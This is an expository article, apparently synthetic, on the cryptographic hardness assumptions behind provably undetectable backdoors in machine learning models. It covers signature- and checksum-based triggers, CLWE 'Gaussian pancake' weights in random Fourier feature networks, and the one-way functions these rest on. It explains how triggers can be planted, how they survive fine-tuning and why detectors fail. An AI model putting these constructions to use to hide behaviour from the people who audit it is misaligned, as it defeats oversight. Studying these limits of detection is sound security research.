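# Hardness assumptions behind undetectable backdoors and related impossibility results in machine learning

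## What is an undetectable backdoor, and what does a hardness assumption do in the proof?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change the model's output on inputs of their choice, while the model behaves normally for everybody else. For years researchers judged how well a backdoor was hidden by running existing detection tools against it. In 2022 cryptographers began to prove that, for certain kinds of model, no efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet, can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Nearly all of these proofs start from a hardness assumption, an unproven claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain computational problem. An efficient algorithm may use randomness, and its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

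*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A bank pays an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on held-out records and finds it accurate. This test would expose a poor model, but it covers only typical records. Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells that change to customers. The question is whether the bank can detect this.

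### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Formally, the story has three algorithms. Train, the honest procedure, draws labelled examples from the bank's data and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Backdoor, which Snoogle uses instead, draws examples from the same data but returns both a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key. Activate takes any input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

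"Nearby" has to mean quite a small distance, because classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong) even without a backdoor. In high dimensions, these exist at a distance of about √d, because a random input with d coordinates very probably lies that close to the boundary between the two classes. The backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues needs to move an input only about d^ε, for some small ε. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1/4, that is 10 instead of 100.

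A backdoor is undetectable with respect to a particular Train if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. Backdoor must therefore preserve accuracy, or the bank's routine accuracy check would tell them apart. Snoogle also needs Train to be randomized, because if it were deterministic, a bank with the training data could rerun it and compare the weights. Real training does use random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. In their strongest constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with those numbers and leave the data and the training algorithm unchanged.

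### What the detector gets to see

A detector, or distinguisher, is an algorithm that tries to decide whether a given model is clean or backdoored. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes every efficient detector that can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it also escapes efficient detectors that can read the whole model, including its weights and architecture. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates each definition with a kind of client. In the black-box case, a company without machine learning staff hands over its data and tests the model it gets back on new inputs. In the white-box case, a company that has the expertise but lacks the computers specifies the architecture and training procedure, and can then examine the weights closely.

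*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy backdoor that is black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable. The trainer picks a random password and adds a rule to the model: if the lowest bits of the input contain the password, output whatever the neighbouring bits request, and otherwise classify as usual. If the password has 256 bits, a tester who submits a billion inputs, about 2³⁰, hits it with a probability of at most about 2⁻²²⁶, so queries reveal practically nothing. A tester who opens the model finds the password written in it and recognises the backdoor every time. Any backdoor that is white-box undetectable is also black-box undetectable because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a detector with the full description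 can also run every test that needs only queries. White-box undetectability is therefore strictly the stronger property.

The toy backdoor has another flaw: anyone who reads the password, or sees it used once, can use it too. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor without this flaw non-replicable, and they define the property by comparing two attackers. Both have the model, but one may also request backdoored versions of any polynomial number of inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests do not noticeably improve the chance of producing a new backdoored input. The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) use a simpler condition, that nobody without the key can find a working x′. This condition may be impossible to satisfy, since a model can have natural adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor.

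Undetectability and non-replicability are independent. In one of the white-box constructions, Activate adds the key to the input. Under the hardness assumption, no efficient detector can find this backdoor in the weights, but an observer who sees one pair (x, x′) can recover the key by subtracting x from x′.

### Advantage, and what counts as negligible

Let a detector D output 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

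advantage of D = | Pr[D outputs 1 on a model from Backdoor] − Pr[D outputs 1 on a model from Train] |

A detector that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define the same quantity through a game. A challenger flips a fair coin to choose a clean or a backdoored model, the detector guesses which it received, and the advantage is |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|. A detector that flags 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones guesses correctly 56% of the time, so its advantage is 0.12, which is also the difference between the two rates. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues measured a mean advantage of 0.12 for three existing detection tools across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, but their theorem covers every efficient detector.

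A backdoor is usually called undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. Here n is the security parameter, a number that sets the size of the secret and grows with the model. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n³ is not, even though 1/n³ is only one in a million when n = 100. The requirement is this strict because a detector can combine evidence from many models. If a detector with advantage ε receives independently produced models, all clean or all backdoored, it can tell which with near certainty after on the order of 1/ε² of them. For ε = 0.12 that is about 70 models. For ε = 1/n³ it is n⁶, or a trillion models at n = 100, which is impractical but still polynomial, and so still efficient by the definition. If the advantage is negligible, no polynomial number of models is enough.

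Choudhary and colleagues' theorem does not meet the standard, because it shows only that the advantage tends to zero as the network's layers grow wider. An advantage of 1/log₂ d, where d is the width, would satisfy their definition, and it equals 0.11 at a width of 512.

### How the proof runs

A reduction connects the conjecture to the backdoor by turning any solver for one problem into a solver for another. In one example, Train draws a network's first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. Backdoor instead draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but contains a secret pattern. The hard problem is to tell samples from the two distributions apart.

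Now suppose that an efficient detector D with advantage ε exists. We are given a batch of vectors, either all Gaussian or all patterned, and must decide which. We install the vectors as the first layer of a network, train the output layer on data exactly as Train would, give D the finished network with all its weights, and return D's output as our answer. The network has exactly the distribution that Train produces if the vectors are Gaussian, and exactly the distribution that Backdoor produces if they are patterned. This procedure therefore solves the problem with the same advantage ε, in D's running time plus one training run. If the problem is hard, ε must be negligible, so no useful D exists.

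The procedure needs only samples, not the secret pattern. It works with any efficient method of training the output layer, because it just runs that method. Goldwasser and colleagues can therefore cover training methods designed to resist adversarial examples without analysing any of them individually. The theorem also covers the spectral methods that practitioners use against backdoors, with no separate analysis, because a spectral method that worked here would solve the hard problem.

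A similar argument applies when the detector can only query the model. In the black-box construction, the backdoored model's output differs from the original model's only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Any detector that finds a difference must have submitted a valid signature, so anyone could use that detector to forge signatures.

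A reduction can lose some of a detector's advantage. Choudhary and colleagues modify several layers, and their proof replaces clean layers with backdoored ones one at a time. With three layers, a detector whose overall advantage is 0.3 must gain at least 0.1 at one of the steps, and only this 0.1 carries over to the hard problem. A polynomial loss doesn't affect the theorem as stated, but it weakens the guarantee for a network of a given size.

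The proof always shows only that no efficient detector exists if the problem is hard. Nobody has proved that any of the problems in question are hard, and doing so would be very difficult, since a proof that one-way functions (functions easy to compute and hard to invert on a random output) exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. An algorithm that broke the assumption would remove the guarantee, but showing that it also exposed the backdoor would require a separate argument.

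### Hard in which sense?

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on instances drawn at random. Backdoors need average-case hardness because the Backdoor algorithm draws its key at random. A problem that is easy on 99.9% of its instances can still be hard in the worst case, and a trainer who relied on it would leave 999 backdoors in 1,000 exposed. For one construction, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard in the worst case, even for quantum algorithms. This worst-case assumption is enough because of an earlier theorem by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, which shows that an algorithm that solved random instances of the problem behind the backdoor would solve the lattice problems on every lattice.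 For another construction, Goldwasser and colleagues assume the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a purely random graph from one with a hidden set of k mutually connected nodes when k is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. This conjecture is already about average-case hardness, but it is not known to follow from the worst-case hardness of any problem.

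Hardness assumptions also differ in strength. A problem is polynomially hard if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and subexponentially hard if no algorithm solves it within 2^(n^δ) steps, for some constant δ > 0. For n = 1,000,000, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes 10¹⁸ of them, one that needs n^(log₂ n) takes about 10¹²⁰, and one that needs 2^√n takes about 10³⁰¹. A problem whose best algorithm takes n^(log₂ n) steps is polynomially hard but not subexponentially hard. Planted clique cannot be subexponentially hard, because a search through all groups of roughly 2 log₂ n nodes finds the clique in n^(O(log n)) steps. The known constructions of program obfuscation require subexponential hardness.

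For the bank, the most important gap is between an asymptotic claim and security at a given size. "Negligible" and "polynomial" describe what happens as n grows without limit, so a theorem in those terms doesn't rule out a detector that works on every model anyone will ever build. Cryptographers who deploy a system therefore estimate how many operations the best known attack would need at the chosen key length, and 2¹²⁸ is a common target. The backdoor theorems mostly come without such estimates, and the required sizes can be awkward. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the input must be longer than n, and for a warm-up construction they suggest thinking of n as 2,048. The bank's entire loan record is probably shorter than 2,048 bits.

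To keep the change to the input small, the lattice-based backdoor hides its pattern in only D^(1/c) of the D input coordinates, for a constant c that the trainer chooses. The proof then rests on the hardness of lattice problems of dimension D^(1/c). With D = 10,000 and c = 4, the dimension is 10, at which lattice problems are easy. Detection may still be difficult, since the detector does not know which 10 coordinates to examine, but the theorem does not show this. A dimension of 512, typical of the smaller lattice schemes in use, would require about 69 billion input coordinates at c = 4. At c = 2 it would require 262,144, the number of pixels in a 512 × 512 greyscale image, and the trigger would alter 512 of them. The guarantee may therefore still be useful at realistic sizes, but with a more visible trigger.

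### The main results

A hardness assumption can help prove that a backdoor is hidden or, separately, that nobody without the key can use it. The clearest case is the backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), which makes distant inputs produce almost the same output. It is statistically hidden, meaning that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The proof uses the hardness assumption to show that nobody without the key can find such pairs of inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites a related backdoor in language models that no efficient attacker can trigger even with access to all the weights, although the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability.

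The table uses four more terms. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations modulo a number from random ones. Continuous LWE (CLWE) is a version with Gaussian vectors and a hidden periodic direction. Sparse PCA detection is the problem of deciding whether Gaussian samples have slightly more variance along a hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a compiler that turns any two programs of equal size that compute the same function into outputs that no efficient algorithm can tell apart.

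| Result | Model class | Assumption | What the assumption protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature backdoor | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Hiding from queries; exclusive use |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier backdoor | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Worst-case lattice problems, through CLWE | Hiding from a reader of the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU backdoor | One hidden layer of random ReLU units (zero for negative input) | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | Hiding from a reader of the weights |
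| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network that the trainer obfuscates before release | One-way functions and iO | Hiding from a reader of the weights; exclusive use |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA detection | Hiding from a reader of the weights |
| Language-model backdoor cited in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | Transformers with cryptographic functions built into the weights | Security of those functions | Exclusive use |
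| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen Gaussian first layer, under further restrictions | Lattice problems (LWE) | Exclusive use; hiding needs no assumption |

The entries also differ in what they count as a clean model, which accounts for some of their apparent generality. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that iO alone could give white-box undetectability for natural training procedures. Kalavasis and colleagues obtain it by making obfuscation the last step of Train, so that honestly trained models are unreadable too. A pre-trained network is one fixed set of weights, with no distribution of clean models to compare it with, so Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. They prove that, under a condition on the classifier's margins, the noisy copies make the same predictions as the original, and they argue that a sound detector must pass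 every such copy. That argument fits a detector whose verdict depends only on the model's behavior, but it is weaker for a bank that knows how the network was trained and would find unexplained noise in the weights suspicious in itself.

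## What is needed to hide a backdoor from someone who can only query the model?

To hide a backdoor from a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs, a trainer needs a secret too long to guess, but no unproven assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues first build such a backdoor with a checksum, then replace the checksum with a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key. The signature requires a hardness assumption, which mainly serves to limit who can use the backdoor.

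### A checksum as the trigger

The trainer starts with any neural network N and a number n, splits the input coordinates into n groups of nearly equal size, and draws a secret string v of n random bits. The checksum of an input has one bit per group, which is 1 if the group has an odd number of non-negative coordinates and 0 if it has an even number. If the checksum equals v, the backdoored network outputs the sign of one designated coordinate, x_out. Otherwise it outputs N(x). Any Boolean circuit can be rewritten as a neural network of the same depth, so extra units added to N can compute the checksum and choose between the two outputs.

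Suppose six coordinates are split into two groups of three, and v = (1, 0). An input with signs (+, −, +) and (+, −, −) has two non-negative coordinates in the first group and one in the second, so its parities are (0, 1) and it does not trigger the backdoor. Flipping one sign in each group changes the parities to (1, 0), which triggers it. In general, the trainer flips at most one sign per group, plus one more if x_out must change too, so at most n + 1 coordinates change sign and their magnitudes stay the same.

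The change to the input can be very small. In a greyscale image of 65,536 pixels, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, n = 128 gives groups of 512 pixels. About half of the groups already have the right parity. In each of the other 64 or so, the trainer flips the sign of one pixel and can pick the one closest to zero. If the pixel values were spread evenly, that pixel would be about 0.002 from zero, and flipping its sign would move it by 0.004. Only x_out might have to move further.

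### Why queries do not find it

Imagine running the tester against the clean network N. This produces a list of queries x₁, …, x_q that has nothing to do with v, because N does not contain v. Now run the same tester, with the same random choices, against the backdoored network. The answers are identical, and so is every following query, until some query has parities equal to v. The q queries have at most q different parity strings between them, and v is equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ strings, so

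Pr[some query triggers the backdoor] ≤ q / 2ⁿ.

If no query triggers the backdoor, the tester gives the same verdict on both networks, so its advantage is also at most q/2ⁿ. With n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion queries, the bound is 2⁻⁸⁸, or roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁷. At a million queries a second, that many would take 13 days, and an even chance of success would take about 5 × 10²⁴ years.

The argument assumes only that the number of queries is limited and that v is random. It holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power between queries and a complete copy of the clean network N. A polynomial-time tester can make only polynomially many queries, so the checksum backdoor is black-box undetectable in the formal sense, without relying on any conjecture.

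Like the password in the toy backdoor, v is visible to anyone who opens the network. People who see the backdoor in use can copy it too. If the bank's records contain three applications that triggered it, an observer can multiply the three signs at each coordinate, treating non-negative as −1 and negative as +1. In the resulting sign pattern, the parity of each group is vᵢ + vᵢ + vᵢ modulo 2, which equals vᵢ. Anyone with three triggering inputs can therefore make a fourth without knowing v or how the coordinates are grouped. With enough examples, an observer can also work out the grouping and then alter any input to trigger the backdoor.

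### What a signature adds

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ on a message, and Verify uses vk to accept or reject a message-signature pair. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if an efficient attacker who has vk and can request signatures on any messages has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that they did not receive.

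Goldwasser and colleagues read the bits of an input as three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and n bits σ. From any model h they build

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the key holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to the output they want, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most √(n + 1). For inputs made of real numbers, the signs of the coordinates can encode the bits, as in the checksum.

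The security proof relies on the backdoored model containing vk but not sk, so that an outsider who has only vk can build the complete model. Suppose a detector D distinguishes h̃ from h by queries with advantage ε. A forger who receives vk builds h̃, runs D on it, and checks each of D's queries with Verify. The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so with probability at least ε, D queries such an input, and the forger outputs it as a forgery. If D has advantage 0.01 and runs for an hour, the forger succeeds with probability at least 1% in an hour plus the time for the checks. Because the reduction loses little, the guarantee also holds for concrete parameters: if the best attack on the signature scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, a detector with a substantial advantage takes nearly as many.

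The same proof applies to someone who reads the code. The forger can give this reader the full description of h̃, and any input the reader finds on which h̃ and h differ contains a forged signature, so no efficient reader can produce even one triggering input. But the reader can see that the model contains a signature verifier, which is enough to identify it as backdoored. Goldwasser and colleagues describe lattice-based signature schemes whose verification fits into a network of depth 4. They expect such a network to look more natural, but they do not prove that the verifier is hidden from a reader.

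Unforgeability also protects the backdoor from the bank's fine-tuning. The bank can't produce triggering inputs, so it retrains only on ordinary ones, which leave the verifier's final unit inactive. If that unit is a ReLU or a threshold gate, the gradient for the weights inside the verifier is zero, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged whatever the loss function.

### Why examples do not help

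In the definition of non-replicability, the attacker may also ask for backdoored versions of inputs of their choice. In the reduction, the forger answers by requesting signatures, which the definition of unforgeability allows. If the attacker then produces a new input with a valid signature, the forger has a new valid pair, which breaks unforgeability. The attacker can therefore succeed only with inputs that carry no valid signature, and on those h̃ behaves exactly like h. Any success must come from an ordinary adversarial example of h. An attacker without backdoored examples could also find one by generating a fresh key pair, putting the new verification key into the model, and answering the first attacker's requests with the new signing key.

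The signature scheme has to be strongly unforgeable because ordinary unforgeability doesn't rule out a new signature on a message that has already been signed. In ECDSA, for example, if the pair of numbers (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, N − s) for the same message, where N is a fixed public number. Anyone who saw one ECDSA-backdoored input could therefore construct another. The second input would trigger the same output for the same w, so the damage is slight, but the construction would no longer meet the definition.

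The signature also has to cover every part of the input except itself. If it left out some coordinates, an observer could change those coordinates in a triggering input and get a new triggering input. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the theorem and its proof but allows the signed message to be a specific feature of the input.

The definition of non-replicability in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper has a small loophole. The attacker must output two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the definition requires only that the second was not among the examples received. An attacker can therefore submit a received example as the first input and the same example with one bit of its signature changed as the second. The change invalidates the signature, so the model goes back to its original answer, and the attacker wins without having learned anything.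 Requiring that neither input was a received example closes the loophole, and the proof then works as intended.

A bank that suspects one approved application can use the same trick to confirm its suspicion, by changing each bit in turn and seeing whether the approval disappears. This does not contradict undetectability, which applies to a detector that has no examples of the backdoor in use.

### A keyed check instead of a signature

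A pseudorandom function F_k has a secret key k, and nobody without the key can tell it from a truly random function by querying it. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a tutorial by Bogdanov and Rosen, lists message authentication among its uses. The sender attaches the tag F_k(m) to a message m, and a receiver who also has k recomputes the tag and compares. A backdoored model can run the same check on an input (w, y, σ), outputting (−1)^y if σ = F_k(w, y) and the original model's output h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

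Replacing F_k with a truly random function changes an efficient tester's advantage only negligibly, because a tester that noticed the replacement could distinguish F_k from a random function, contradicting its pseudorandomness. The correct tag for each message is then a random n-bit string that the tester has to guess, so q queries succeed with probability at most q/2ⁿ, as with the checksum. Examples do not help, because a random function's value on one message is independent of its value on any other. This backdoor is therefore as good as the signature against observers who cannot read the weights.

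An assumption is necessary here only because the number of examples has no limit. If the trainer knew that at most t examples would ever become public, they could replace F_k with a random polynomial of degree t over a large finite field. Knowing its values at t points reveals nothing about its value at any other point, so the protection would be unconditional. The key would be the polynomial's t + 1 coefficients, so it would grow with the number of examples the trainer wanted to allow.

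A tag differs from a signature when someone can inspect the network. The network must contain k to recompute the tag, so anyone who reads k can compute the tag for any input and use the backdoor as freely as the trainer. The same problem arises in any design that stores a secret signing key in the network. Kalavasis and colleagues note that their signature backdoor stays non-replicable only if the trainer obfuscates the final network, because otherwise anyone inspecting it could read the secret key. A network that contains only the public verification key avoids this problem.

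### One-way functions are enough

Digital signatures and pseudorandom functions both exist if and only if one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to invert) exist. Signatures therefore need no stronger assumption than pseudorandom functions, even though anyone can verify a signature and only one person can produce it.

Secure signatures require one-way functions, and the proof is short. In *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (1990), Rompel considered the function that maps Gen's random bits to the public key. Anyone who could invert it could take a public key, recover random bits that produce it, rerun Gen on them, and obtain a working signing key. If the scheme is secure, this function must therefore be one-way.

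The other direction starts with Lamport's one-time signature scheme. To prepare to sign a message of m bits, the signer chooses two random strings for each position, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1, and publishes the value of a one-way function f on each. The signature reveals the string that matches the message's bit at each position. To forge a signature on a different message, an attacker must invert f in at least one position. Signing a second message would reveal both strings wherever the messages differ, so each new message needs a new set of public values, which the signer must also sign. With m = 256 and 256-bit values, that set has 131,072 bits, but the scheme can sign only 256.

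Naor and Yung solved this in 1989 by signing a short hash of the new set. For an input fixed in advance, it must be infeasible to find a second input with the same hash, since otherwise a forger could substitute their own public values. Naor and Yung built such a hash function from any one-way permutation, which maps its inputs one-to-one onto strings of the same length. A general one-way function can be much harder to use. Rompel's example takes two strings x and y and returns g(x) followed by a fixed string, where g is a one-way permutation. This function is one-way, but anyone can change y and get the same output. Most of Rompel's paper describes how to turn an arbitrary one-way function, step by step, into one for which such collisions are hard to find. Rompel defines security as ordinary unforgeability, and a standard strengthening gives strong unforgeability from the same assumption.

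Pseudorandom functions can be built from one-way functions in two steps. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) showed that one-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from random. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) had already shown how to build a pseudorandom function from a generator. The construction applies a generator that doubles the length of its input to the key k. It keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of the message is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then applies the generator to that half and continues through all the bits. A 128-bit message takes 128 steps. The function behaves like a table with 2¹²⁸ random entries, but the table never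 has to be written down.

These theorems show that the tools exist if one-way functions do, but the general constructions are too large to use. *Inaccessible Entropy II* (2021) gives a simpler proof of Rompel's theorem and shortens the hash from about n⁸ bits to about n⁷, where n is the input length of the one-way function. At n = 128, ignoring constants, one hash would still take about 70 terabytes. Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* puts the random input of Håstad and colleagues' generator at about n⁸ bits, or 9 petabytes for the same n. Cryptographers therefore use specific schemes, and anyone who builds a backdoor from one of them relies on the hardness of that scheme's own problem. The general theorem is still useful because it states the minimum requirement, and researchers are still extending it. *Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions* (Branco and Malavolta,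 2025) shows that one-way functions are also necessary and sufficient for signatures that any t out of n key holders can produce together. With such a scheme, the people behind a backdoor could ensure that none of them can use it alone.

### How good is the evidence for one-way functions?

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP. To see why, let y be an output of some efficiently computable function f. The question "does f map some input that begins with 0 to y?" is an NP question, because anyone can check a proposed input quickly. If P = NP, a fast algorithm can answer it, and answering similar questions for each later bit gives a complete input, so no function is one-way. The converse is not known. As Håstad and colleagues point out, P could differ from NP without one-way functions existing, because the hard instances of NP problems might be too rare or too difficult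 to generate.

The evidence that one-way functions exist is therefore that attacks on particular candidates have failed. Håstad and colleagues list factoring the product of two large random primes, computing discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, problems from coding theory, and the subset sum problem with suitable parameters. The assumption requires only that one of these candidates, or any other function, be one-way, so breaking one of them would not refute it. This makes it the safest of the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems. If no one-way functions existed, there would be no secure signatures or pseudorandom functions either, but the checksum's query bound would still hold.

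A large, reliable quantum computer could solve factoring and discrete logarithms in polynomial time using Shor's algorithm (1994). This would break RSA and ECDSA, which are used for most of today's digital signatures. In response, NIST, the US standards institute, published two replacement signature standards on 13 August 2024, according to its web page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, last updated 16 June 2026). These are ML-DSA, which is lattice-based, and SLH-DSA, which is hash-based. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, says they serve the same purpose as RSA and ECDSA. A third scheme, FALCON (also called FN-DSA), was still in development.

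| Scheme | Hard problem | Large quantum computer | Status in 2026 | Signature length, smallest or common version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factoring | Breaks it | In wide use | 2,048 bits |
| ECDSA | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Breaks it | In wide use | 512 bits |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Lattice problems | No efficient attack known | Final since August 2024 | 19,360 bits |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Security of a hash function | No efficient attack known | Final since August 2024; draft of April 2026 adds parameter sets | 62,848 bits |
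| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Lattice problems | No efficient attack known | In development | 5,328 bits |

SLH-DSA is the closest of these to the constructions of Lamport and of Naor and Yung, since it relies only on a hash function. The two lattice schemes rely on the assumed hardness of problems related to learning with errors, and the evidence for that hardness is a separate subject. NIST is evaluating more signature schemes and published a report on the first round in October 2024.

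The last column of the table also matters for a backdoor, because the signature has to fit into the input. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value carries one bit in its sign, an ECDSA signature occupies 0.3% of them, an ML-DSA signature 13%, and an SLH-DSA signature 42%. About half of those occupied values would have to change sign. Packing several bits into the low-order digits of each value would make the change less visible, but the quantum-resistant schemes would still produce much larger triggers than ECDSA.

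A trainer who used ECDSA today could not replace the key in a model after delivering it, so once a large quantum computer existed, anyone with the model's code could compute sk from vk and use the backdoor. A tester limited to ordinary queries would gain nothing from a quantum computer, because the tester never sees vk. Any given message-signature pair is valid under at most four of the roughly 2²⁵⁶ possible ECDSA public keys, so q queries trigger the backdoor with probability at most about 4q/2²⁵⁶, however fast the tester's computer is.

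## How does continuous learning with errors hide a backdoor in a network's weights?

A signature verifier is easy to spot in a network's code. To hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues start from a kind of network whose weights are nearly all random. The dishonest trainer replaces the random weights with others that look equally random but share a secret pattern. Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) provides both the pattern and the reason to think nobody can find it.

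### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap way to train non-linear classifiers. Training takes three steps:

1. Draw m vectors g₁, …, g_m, each with D independent Gaussian coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and m phases θ₁, …, θ_m, uniform between 0 and 1. Here D is the number of input coordinates.
2. Turn each input x into m features, φⱼ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gⱼ, x⟩ + θⱼ)), where ⟨gⱼ, x⟩ is the inner product.
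3. Train output weights w on these features. The classifier returns the sign of the score S(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

Only w depends on the data, so training is no harder than fitting a linear classifier. The result is non-linear because the features encode distance. Averaged over the random draws, φ(x)φ(x′) equals ½·exp(−2π²‖x − x′‖²), which is large for nearby inputs and almost zero for distant ones. With enough features, the classifier behaves like a kernel method, which classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples.

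With D = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the network has 10 million first-layer weights, 10,000 phases and 10,000 output weights, so whoever controls the random number generator controls more than 99.8% of the parameters.

A dishonest trainer needs a vector t whose inner product with every row gⱼ is close to, but not exactly, a whole number plus one half. Adding t to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, so its value becomes roughly the negative of what it was. Exact half-integers would expose the backdoor. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) describes an efficient algorithm, based on LLL lattice reduction, that recovers a hidden direction when the pattern contains no noise.

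### The CLWE problem and Gaussian pancakes

Bruna and colleagues obtained CLWE from learning with errors by replacing the whole-number vectors in its equations with Gaussian ones. Fix a secret vector s of length 1 in d dimensions. Each CLWE sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e mod 1.

"Mod 1" keeps only the fractional part, and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. The problem is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of y.

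The number γ sets how fast z cycles as y moves along the secret direction s. With d = 1,000 and γ = 2√d ≈ 63.2, a vector with ⟨y, s⟩ = 0.300 has γ⟨y, s⟩ = 18.97, so z is about 0.97. At ⟨y, s⟩ = 0.308, z is about 0.48. Someone who knows s can predict z almost perfectly, but a slightly wrong guess at s gives predictions no better than chance, which makes it hard to approach s gradually.

To get vectors for the first layer of a network, Goldwasser and colleagues keep only the samples with z very close to ½ and then drop z. The remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussians in every direction perpendicular to s. Along s, they lie in thin parallel layers, centred almost exactly at (k + ½)/γ for whole numbers k. The layers are about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick, hence the name "Gaussian pancakes". With γ = 63.2 and β = 0.001, the spacing is 0.016 and the thickness 0.000016, and about 380 layers fit between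 −3 and 3, where nearly all the vectors lie.

Bruna and colleagues defined the pancakes with z near 0, but Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the hardness proof works equally well for any other value. The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use z near 0 for a different backdoor, in which the inner products are nearly whole numbers. Adding t to an input therefore leaves every feature unchanged, so two distant inputs get the same output.

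Both parameters have to stay within limits. If γ is small, the layers are few and far apart, and the variance along s differs visibly from 1. Bruna and colleagues use this difference in an attack that computes a covariance matrix and takes time of about exp(γ²). Their hardness theorem requires γ ≥ 2√d, and Goldwasser and colleagues set γ = 2√d. However, Bruna and colleagues use Gaussians with variance 1/(2π) per coordinate, while Goldwasser and colleagues use variance 1. At variance 1, the theorem applies from about γ = 0.8√d, so the trainer could make the trigger 2.5 times shorter and the theorem would still apply.

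The noise β must be at least inverse-polynomial, meaning d⁻ⁱ for some constant i. The reduction of Bruna and colleagues from worst-case lattice problems needs a quantum computer, and it solves those problems only to within a factor of about d/β. Since this factor grows as β shrinks, the hardness of thinner pancakes rests on the stronger assumption that even crude approximations are hard to find. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a simpler, direct reduction from LWE, which also covers the pancakes according to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024).

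### How the key reverses every feature

For now, let the secret s have as many coordinates as the input, so d = D. The dishonest trainer draws s, draws the rows gⱼ from the pancake distribution, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. The backdoor key is t = γs, and Activate returns x + t.

For each row g, the inner product ⟨g, t⟩ equals k + ½ + δ, where k is a whole number that varies from row to row and δ is a small error. The feature at the new input is therefore

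cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + θ + k + ½ + δ)) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + θ + δ)).

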